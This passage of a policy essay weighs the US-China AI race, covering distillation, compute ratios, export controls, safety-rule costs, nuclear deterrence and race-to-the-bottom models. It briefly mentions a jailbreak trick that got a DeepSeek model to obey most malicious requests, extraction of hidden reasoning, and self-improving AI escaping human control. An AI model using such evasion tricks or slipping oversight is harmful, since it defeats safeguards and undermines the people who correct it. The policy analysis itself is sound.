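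Followers can also reuse proven methods. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute (computing power). Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that copying methods helps a follower enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute. American companies also learn from Chinese papers. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

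The leading AI companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Sellers often offer the same products more widely months later, at much lower prices. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and has money left for chips.

Ideas also reach Chinese labs through papers, blog posts and conversations at parties in San Francisco, and spies can steal them. Nobody has credibly estimated how many months these channels save Chinese labs. Stealing a model's weights would have the most abrupt effect, because the thief would get all of the model's capabilities at once. Running the model for many users would still take a lot of compute.

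If American laboratories stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories would gradually run out of new answers to distil and new methods to imitate. If the Americans continued to improve their models but kept them private, distillation would be disrupted most and theft would become more attractive.

### From computing power to months

ChinaTalk's estimate of December 2026 combines Epoch's lag with work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington:

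1. Chinese models are about seven months behind, by date of public release.
2. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
3. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
4. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP calibrated this figure against the little evidence available, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1.

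Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a predicted lag of 6.5 months, close to the observed seven. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

The close fit may be partly luck. If unreleased models add two months to the American lead, the actual lag is nine months. The other kinds of drafting should also make the predicted lag shorter than 6.5 months. The prediction would then be at least 2.5 months too short, so one of the inputs is probably wrong by about that much.

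The value of distillation is the weakest of them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses IFP's figure to liken distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That falls within the range Epoch AI considers plausible, a saving of several times but probably less than ten, though Epoch calls the evidence "patchy". The saving also depends heavily on the test used to measure it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the savings were several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on one of mathematics. Distillation also transfers less ability to smaller student models. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

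*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps a model begin to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. According to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot has attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denied that they came from distillation. The researcher Nathan Lambert takes a middle view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calling the benefits "very jagged", meaning large for some abilities and small for others.

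America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes the opposite position. It notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 and argues that a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent innovation. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag, and Epoch AI tentatively explains the pattern that way. So we can't tell from the regularity of the lag how much China depends on copying.

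If distillation matters little, something else must explain why American laboratories lead by only seven months with 16 times the compute. Chinese laboratories might use their chips much more efficiently, but Epoch AI sees no good reason why laboratories with less compute should discover efficient methods faster. Such laboratories can run fewer experiments and pay researchers less. The other possible explanation is that extra compute adds fewer months to the lead than IFP believes, in which case cutting American compute would also shorten the lead by fewer months.

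### Limiting compute or automated research

The government could slow American labs by restricting what they use, for example by capping their compute or limiting their use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it.

Some arithmetic on the IFP figures shows why. Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For a compute ratio R,

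compute lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R.

Halving American compute reduces R from 16 to 8 and shortens the compute lead by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75. This assumes that Chinese compute stays where it is and that every doubling is worth the same number of months, however much compute a laboratory already has.

However, the actual American lead also depends on distillation, which the compute lead leaves out. If distillation always acts like four times as many chips, halving American compute cuts the effective ratio from 4 to 2 and the actual lead from 6.5 months to 3.25. If distillation instead always recovers half of the compute lead, the actual lead falls only to about 4.9 months. I expect the truth to be nearer the second figure, since a lab gains little by distilling a model that is hardly better than its own. If distillation does nothing and 16 times the compute is worth only seven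 months, halving compute leaves a lead of 5.25 months. On all three assumptions the United States stays ahead by about three to five months, but with much less room for mistakes.

How long a lead a compute advantage gives is uncertain. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or roughly 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has only five times China's compute and expects a lead of three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. The compute ratios differ so much partly because IFP compares the top laboratories while others compare whole countries.

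The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from using AI to speed up AI research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. An early limit would therefore take away little of the United States' lead. A later one would take away more, because companies with more compute can run more automated researchers, and the limit would remove a growing American advantage.

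Under either kind of limit, the visible gap would also shrink, but later than the true one. New American releases would be weaker than without the limit, and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy.

### Holding models back before release

American laboratories could also keep developing models at full speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before, but thinks American regulation is heading this way. It expects longer delays to preserve and possibly widen the true gap between American and Chinese capabilities, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

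The visible gap could do the opposite. ChinaTalk puts China seven months behind released American models and nine months behind the best unreleased ones. The table shows the arithmetic if American companies wait six months longer to release each model, for different degrees of Chinese dependence on American releases.

| Situation | Months behind released US models | Months behind unreleased US models |
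|---|---|---|
| Before the extra delay | 7 | 9 |
| After it, if China does not depend on US releases | 1 | 9 |
| After it, if China slips by half of the delay | 4 | 12 |
| After it, if China slips by the whole delay | 7 | 15 |

The last row is probably too favourable to the United States, since ChinaTalk puts China only 13 or 14 months behind even without drafting. In the second row, an official who watched only public leaderboards would think the country had lost almost its entire lead because of the delay, although the true lead had not changed. A government using this method would need to see the companies' internal test results, or it might abandon the policy because of a loss that had not happened.

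Delay also reduces revenue, because a model earns nothing until customers can use it. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. Longer testing is also better at protecting the public from a dangerous release than at protecting anyone from a dangerous model already running inside the laboratory.

### What safety rules cost in speed

Most actual proposals are much milder than halving compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These measures would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for abilities such as designing biological weapons, and report the results.

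He starts with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, which he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher company salaries, he assumes $25 million per company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expects GPT-6 to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for rules requiring outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thinks campaigners will ask for next. If, without any of these rules, the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

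At Alexander's rate of one to two years for a factor of ten, that difference is three to six days. The figure is rough because it depends on informal conversations and treats delay as a monetary cost. A rule that made every company wait 90 days for a government signature would cost little money but cause a long delay. In 2023, Chinese companies held up new models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules on generative AI and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk. Approval has since become more like registration.

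Alexander accepts that costs could add up. Ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would double it, cutting a tenfold advantage to fivefold. At his rate, that is a loss of about four to seven months. This would be serious, but it is a hundred times the burden he expects from any one of the current bills. He also thinks some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. Under SB 53, companies report how they protect their model weights, which should make Chinese theft harder, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle.

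Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more. IFP projects that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips directly could cut that ratio to about two. Sacks cited the race to oppose safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls, which Alexander considers backwards. Given these projections, he is right, at least if the aim is to stay ahead in frontier models.

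### Blocked accounts, better chips and long pauses

The argument that American labs could safely slow down relies on China's dependence on American models, but that dependence may already be falling. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

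If these defences against distillation hold, Chinese labs will lose much of the help they get from American models, whether or not America slows down. Their lag should then grow from seven months towards 13, giving the United States more time to spend on safety, but a slowdown would then take away little more of that help. The sceptics about distillation will have been right if distillers collect 90% less data for a year and Chinese models stay seven months behind.

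Attackers will probably find ways around the defences, as Anthropic itself predicts. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because many of a model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, take place on the customer's computer. MiniMax's campaign, which targeted coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

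An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The article uses a model to estimate that by the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule blocks will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month. The delay in capability is likely to be smaller. Enforcement is in doubt, and the rule exempts companies that use chips only for recommendation systems.

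Some effects were visible within weeks. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic, which campaigned for tighter controls, predicted in May 2026 that closing the loopholes would produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

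Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap, and analysts told Lin that Huawei's systems could partly fill it by 2027. Memory is still one large obstacle. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing a type of fast memory that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. After that, the same American rule could reduce the American lead by more than it does now.

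A long halt would end the American lead much sooner. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fails if American labs stop, because Chinese labs can also advance on their own. They could keep distilling the American models already on the market and, at their recent pace, would match today's best unreleased models in about nine months. Even if they then slowed down because they had no one to follow, they would be ahead.

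A permanent cap on American compute would also let China catch up, but more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States froze its compute and China doubled its own every year. China would close a 16-fold gap in four years. If distillation continued to have the same effect as quadrupling China's chips, China would catch up in two.

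## How much it matters who leads

A long American pause would eventually put China ahead. How bad that would be depends on what a lead in AI gives a country. It might bring only ordinary economic advantage, such as faster growth and more customers abroad. It might bring a military advantage that helped China take Taiwan or break into American power grids but fell short of domination. At most, it could bring what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world. H, the harm of a Chinese lead relative to an American one, is many times larger for world domination than for lost sales. These advantages also require leads of very different lengths.

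| What the leader would gain | How long the lead would have to last | What could make a shorter lead enough |
|---|---|---|
| Economic advantage | Years, while businesses adopt the better AI | Growth that the follower can never match |
| Military advantage short of domination | Weeks or months for hacking, years for new weapons and training | A war that starts while the lead exists |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Probably years, while the leader builds the means to neutralise nuclear forces | A sudden acceleration of AI research |

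### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent defence of premise 3 is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Autocrats have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited how repressive they could be. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and expects better models to make such systems cheaper and more thorough. It also argues that the political systems where the best AI is created will shape the rules for its use everywhere.

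On military power, Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It claims a government could deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Its best example is hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

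Amodei describes the worst outcome in more detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, surveillance that reads every message and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda from an AI agent that has learned about its user over years, and an AI that plans diplomacy and war, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He writes that a country with such AI would consistently outwit a country without it, as humans would in a war against mice.

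The *2028* paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the good one, the United States has the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic expects from tighter controls, so China cannot match a major American release of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster than the United States does in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap, adequate AI to poorer countries.

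Although Anthropic's introduction warns that China might overtake America, Chinese models do not lead in either detailed scenario. In the bad one, they are about as far behind as they have been since 2023. Anthropic is therefore defending a stronger claim than premise 3, that even a small American lead would be dangerous. That claim is true only if AI changes the balance of power quickly and China is better than America at using it.

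### How quickly better models become power

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes both assumptions. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it mattered most in communications, transport and logistics rather than in eye-catching weapons.

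Ding expects similar delays with AI because organisations have to change how they work. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product entirely from AI-written code, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. An army would need the same adjustment on a much larger scale. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large providers such as Alibaba Cloud, and by his measure China is well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military.

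If he is right, a lead of a few months in 2028 would have little effect on national power, and governments should think in terms of a decade or more. Export controls would then look worse, since China would have time to replace American chips with its own.

Ding is less convincing about timing. He mocks Anthropic for moving its date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but a forecast that slips by a year or two may still be roughly right. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. One of Ding's readers objected that he dismisses recursive self-improvement, which could speed up both model development and the work of fitting models into organisations.

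Ding's evidence fits some military uses better than others. An army that wants new drones must manufacture them, train crews and rewrite its plans, while a hacking unit can use a better model within days. Ding grants that Anthropic's Mythos example has some validity, because Chinese rules may require laboratories to report vulnerabilities to the government, though the rules are vague about who must do so. He isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But if a Chinese unit had such a model two months before American defenders did, the defenders would have to use older tools in the meantime.

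Economic advantage depends less on being first. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a guest article in ChinaTalk, fear that if China developed transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might bring growth of 10–20% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises China's growth from 2% to 10%, and that America's growth rises in the same way seven months later. In those seven months China's economy would gain on America's by a factor of

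(1.10 ÷ 1.02)^(7/12) ≈ 1.045,

or about 4.5%. If growth rose to 20%, the gain would be about 10%. Either would be a serious loss for the United States, but the ratio between the two economies would then stop changing, because both would be growing at the same rate. For the gap to widen exponentially, American growth would have to stay lower for good, perhaps because American businesses adopted AI less widely or had too few chips.

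### Electricity, cars and a bear

Scott Alexander makes a related argument from history in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, and Karl Benz or Henry Ford the car race. They got rich, but their countries did not come to dominate the world. Computers had a long line of inventors, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. Every developed country has all three technologies today. Alexander argues that if AI is only as important as these, a country two years behind will have slightly worse AI but can copy the leader and catch up.

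The comparison leaves out what countries did with the technologies. Prasad and Welch point out that America's large car industry helped it produce tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, when American factories made two-thirds of what the Allies needed. This supports Alexander's view that it matters little who comes first, since Benz, who invented the car, was German. But it counts against his broader claim that cars left the balance of power unchanged, because the country that made the most cars had a great advantage in the war. For AI, that would make chips, power stations and adoption more important than the date of a breakthrough, which is close to Ding's view.

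Another common objection to talk of a race is that AI has no finish line. Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point after which one side has won for good. If there is no such point, a country that falls behind can recover, and Bessent's claim of "no day after tomorrow" is wrong.

Prasad and Welch draw the opposite lesson. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, where only the order at the end matters, from an indefinite race, where falling behind at any moment can be dangerous. They illustrate the indefinite race with a joke: two friends see a bear running at them, and one stops to put on running shoes. The other shouts that nobody can outrun a bear. "I only have to outrun you," the first replies. Their main historical example of an indefinite race is the naval rivalry before the First World War.

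The joke about outrunning a bear works because the bear eats the slower friend, however small the gap between them. For a lead in AI to matter, though, a rival country has to be able to do something with it before the other side catches up. Prasad and Welch give the example of Taiwan. If Xi saw that China had drawn level with the United States and did not expect this to last, he might attack while he could. The historian Nicholas Mulder calls such now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia".

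This is a real danger, but a short lead is enough to avert it. The same pressure can also affect a country that is falling further behind. Mulder's own examples include Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become more dependent on America every year. By that reasoning, a rapidly growing American lead could tempt China to act over Taiwan before its position got worse. This pressure is a reason to keep China from overtaking the United States, but it doesn't show that a longer lead always makes war less likely.

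### A sudden intelligence explosion

Alexander makes an exception to his comparison for AI that reaches a threshold at which it could rapidly redesign itself. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons more than stealth bombers. When America invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse aircraft, but when it invented nuclear weapons, they had nothing that could destroy even half a city. In his example, people go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships.

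He is sceptical that this will happen, since AI research often runs short of computing power. He also thinks that whoever won such a race would probably lose control of the AI, because nobody could check and correct it while it rewrote itself many times in one night. He therefore argues that some advocates of racing are inconsistent. They dismiss the alignment problem by saying that AI is just another technology, then reject any delay because they think the race is decisive.

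That is a fair objection to anyone who holds both views, but it leaves out the cases between a gradual technology and an overnight explosion. Amodei worries that recursive self-improvement could give the leader a "runaway advantage". The process could take a year or two, with time to test each generation. If AI research ran ten times as fast as now, a seven-month lead would contain nearly six years of progress at today's speed, so the leader would be much further ahead in ability without being any further ahead in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capabilities.

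Rapid acceleration would also make copying less useful, because a follower that reproduced a seven-month-old model would be further behind the best one. At the present pace, copying is a strong reason to doubt that any lead will become decisive. American laboratories could copy Chinese models too, especially if China's best models were still open-weight.

### From better AI to world domination

Even with far better AI, a country would have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons before it could dictate terms. It would need a first strike that destroyed nearly all of them, or a defence that stopped nearly all of the missiles fired in return. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one of the more concrete accounts of how AI might make this possible. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to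 a tenth. The leading country could then afford satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the price of a weapon relative to the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, missile defence would become cheap. But that is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut Pimpale forecasts would reduce the price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

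Even a tenfold cost cut looks hard, judging by Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies. Research takes 28–48% of their spending and administration 21–22%, leaving 31–51% for production. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production to become somewhat cheaper, because the prices of bought-in components include their suppliers' research costs. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

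The political scientist James Fearon reaches the opposite conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A country that feared for its nuclear weapons could disconnect their controls from outside networks, build decoys, or move missile submarines into large lakes where enemy ships cannot hunt them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. The attacker would have to defeat all these measures at once, through thousands of uncertain steps, without having tested the whole plan.

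Fearon uses North Korea to show what deterrence can do. Its economy is tiny, yet a modest nuclear arsenal protects it from invasion, and the United States has failed to make it give up the arsenal or change its other policies. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* adds that the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia and still cannot coerce it freely. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States has thousands of warheads, so it would face a Chinese AI lead from a far stronger position than North Korea's.

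Amodei agrees that deterrence may hold but considers the stakes too high to rely on it. AI might find nuclear-armed submarines or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. It might also let one country take control of another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Fearon finds persuasion on that scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce mostly distrust and division. These could still badly weaken a country without bringing it under foreign control.

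Fearon's argument about conquest is more convincing, at least while the follower is less than a year or so behind. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and a rival could see many of them being deployed. The rival's own AI would also make its countermeasures cheaper. Pimpale's scenario requires a gap in ability that lasts until the systems are built, which again suggests that AI research would have to accelerate. His case is more persuasive for a large lead in the 2030s than for the lead the United States would lose by delaying a few months.

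Fearon concedes that a lead could matter more in a limited war. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a temporary advantage in hacking could help it disrupt the response. He thinks AI will on balance favour defenders, who can fire at an attacker crossing open ground or water, but defenders need time to prepare. A Chinese lead of a year or two might therefore change the result of a war over Taiwan without threatening the United States with conquest. That would be a serious harm, and it justifies accepting some risk to prevent such a lead.

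Beliefs about domination are dangerous even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A government that thought its rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence might attack first.

### Worse for whom

Chinese citizens have the most to fear from the Communist Party's use of AI, as Amodei says, but an American lead would do little to protect them. The Party can monitor its own population with models a year behind the best, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China". He adds that even if several powers had equally strong AI, each could repress its own people. Keeping China behind might make repression less efficient, but that is a smaller benefit than the phrase "authoritarian AI" suggests.

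A Chinese lead could increase the risk of coercion or war for Taiwan and China's other neighbours. Its effect on more distant countries is less clear. Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance exports have already helped foreign autocrats suppress dissent. Ding counters by citing Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, scholars of internet governance, who doubt that Chinese technology increases digital repression under governments that are not already authoritarian. Ding thinks the belief that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship repeats the mistake Americans made when they expected the internet to spread democracy.

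It matters who leads partly because a leader with weaker safety practices could harm people in every country. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In a test by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If the most capable models came from laboratories with such practices, criminals and terrorists everywhere would have better tools. This may be the most practical reason to prefer American leadership, although China could remove this reason by adopting stricter standards.

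Alexander, by contrast, is optimistic about the most distant stake, which is who holds power after a technological singularity. He argues that there would be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well. He thinks Xi would no longer have a reason to put people in camps, because nobody could revolt against him. This relies on a guess that governments repress people to prevent revolt, but rulers have also persecuted minorities who posed no threat to them. Someone who does not share his optimism should care a great deal who holds such power, and should worry about an American ruler as well as a Chinese one.

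Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. In democracies, as in China, the danger arises because AI tools need few people to operate them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns that someone could seize power by surprise, using drones that would obey unlawful orders professional soldiers might refuse. An article in The Decoder suggests that the products of his own company, Anthropic, could strengthen autocracy in the United States. Claude runs on classified American networks through partners such as Palantir, whose technology immigration officers use to track migrants.

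A simple calculation shows how much this matters to premise 3. Let T be the harm of a lasting tyranny, a the chance that an American monopoly on superintelligence would lead to one, and c the chance that a Chinese monopoly would. Leaving other differences aside,

H = (c − a) × T.

If c were 0.8 and a were 0.2, H would be 0.6T. If American safeguards weakened until a reached 0.5, H would fall to 0.3T, and racing could justify only half as much added risk of catastrophe. Fearon writes that in the extreme case, where AI conferred godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability could make it safe to trust even one's own leaders with them.

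Amodei's remedy is for democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their autocratic opponents. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and require more people to approve the use of autonomous weapons. These limits would lower *a*, which would make an American lead more valuable.

He would also like a coalition of democracies to hold the advantage in AI, which would keep any single president from controlling it. But in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, every frontier laboratory is in the United States. The US government would decide how much access its allies had, and citizens of those countries could not vote in American elections.

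## What competition does to safety

Premise 4 is that the danger added by speed does not outweigh the harm of a Chinese lead. The size of that danger depends partly on how much care developers give up when they compete. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation. Under competition, developers might skip precautions to get ahead, or keep their precautions but build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to control them. Researchers have mostly studied both problems with mathematical models, though a recent experiment looked at how people behave in a simplified race.

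### Cutting precautions to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of the first problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

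A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the rival trails the leader by D.

1. The leader chooses safety s. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D.
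2. If it cuts no further than it must, its AI works with a probability just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can maintain a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting its rival to overtake, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. If D is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead stays the same but e is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Two evenly matched teams take no precautions unless e is zero.

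The e in the formula is the follower's, so if the United States leads, how cautious American developers can be depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. Chinese leaders who expected permanent subjection to the winner would have an e close to 1, and would accept almost any risk of disaster to avoid losing. In this model, American talk of dominance could therefore make American AI less safe even if it had no effect on the lead.

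The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also makes the product better. It assumes that the first AI settles everything, which again relies on the doubtful idea of a finish line. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger they are accepting. A team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

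### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on safety. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

The first case is the easiest to work out. With n equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also accepts more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, and so loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

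The table applies the paper's formulas to e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Teams that know each other's capabilities cut their precautions whenever the contest is close, while a team without this information has to consider that it might win without cutting any. Knowing only one's own capability is usually safer than knowing everyone's, but it can be more dangerous when both enmity and µ are low.

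More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

This result does not show that the United States and China should hide their progress from each other, because the teams in the model choose their safety level only once. They cannot use what they learn to check whether a rival has kept a promise, or slow down because the rival has slowed down. Models in which the players move repeatedly lead to almost the opposite conclusion.

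### Spending a lead on safety

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would itself make AI safer. The United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on alignment at the critical time, which it couldn't do in a close race. This is one of the better replies to worries about speed, because it treats racing now as a way to make time for caution later.

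The Armstrong model supports the claim that a lead is valuable. With e at 1, doubling the lead D from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. The leader in the model has good reason to use its lead for safety, since extra precautions have no downside as long as it still finishes first. A real company would lose revenue during the extra months, so it might prefer to use a longer lead to make profits or get further ahead.

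However, the model doesn't show that racing is a good way to get a lead, because chance sets the lead, D, and no team can increase it by trying harder. In reality, American acceleration might lengthen the lead, or China might respond by accelerating too. American acceleration might also make China more afraid of losing. Suppose it raised D from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised China's e from 0.4 to 0.8. Safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, even though the lead grew by half. If e had stayed at 0.4, safety would have risen to 0.75.

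Aschenbrenner's argument works best for measures that lengthen the lead without making China much more fearful, such as protecting model weights from theft. Chip controls are a harder case because they also antagonise China.

A lead over China is also of limited use for safety if American companies are close to each other. Safety in the model depends on the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. If the best Chinese laboratory were seven months behind but two American laboratories were one month apart, neither American laboratory could spend those seven months on safety while the other kept going. They would have to slow down together, through an agreement, a binding rule or a single national project. The arms-race argument is often used against regulation, and this use therefore makes it harder to get the safety benefit that Aschenbrenner promised.

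### An experiment with two players

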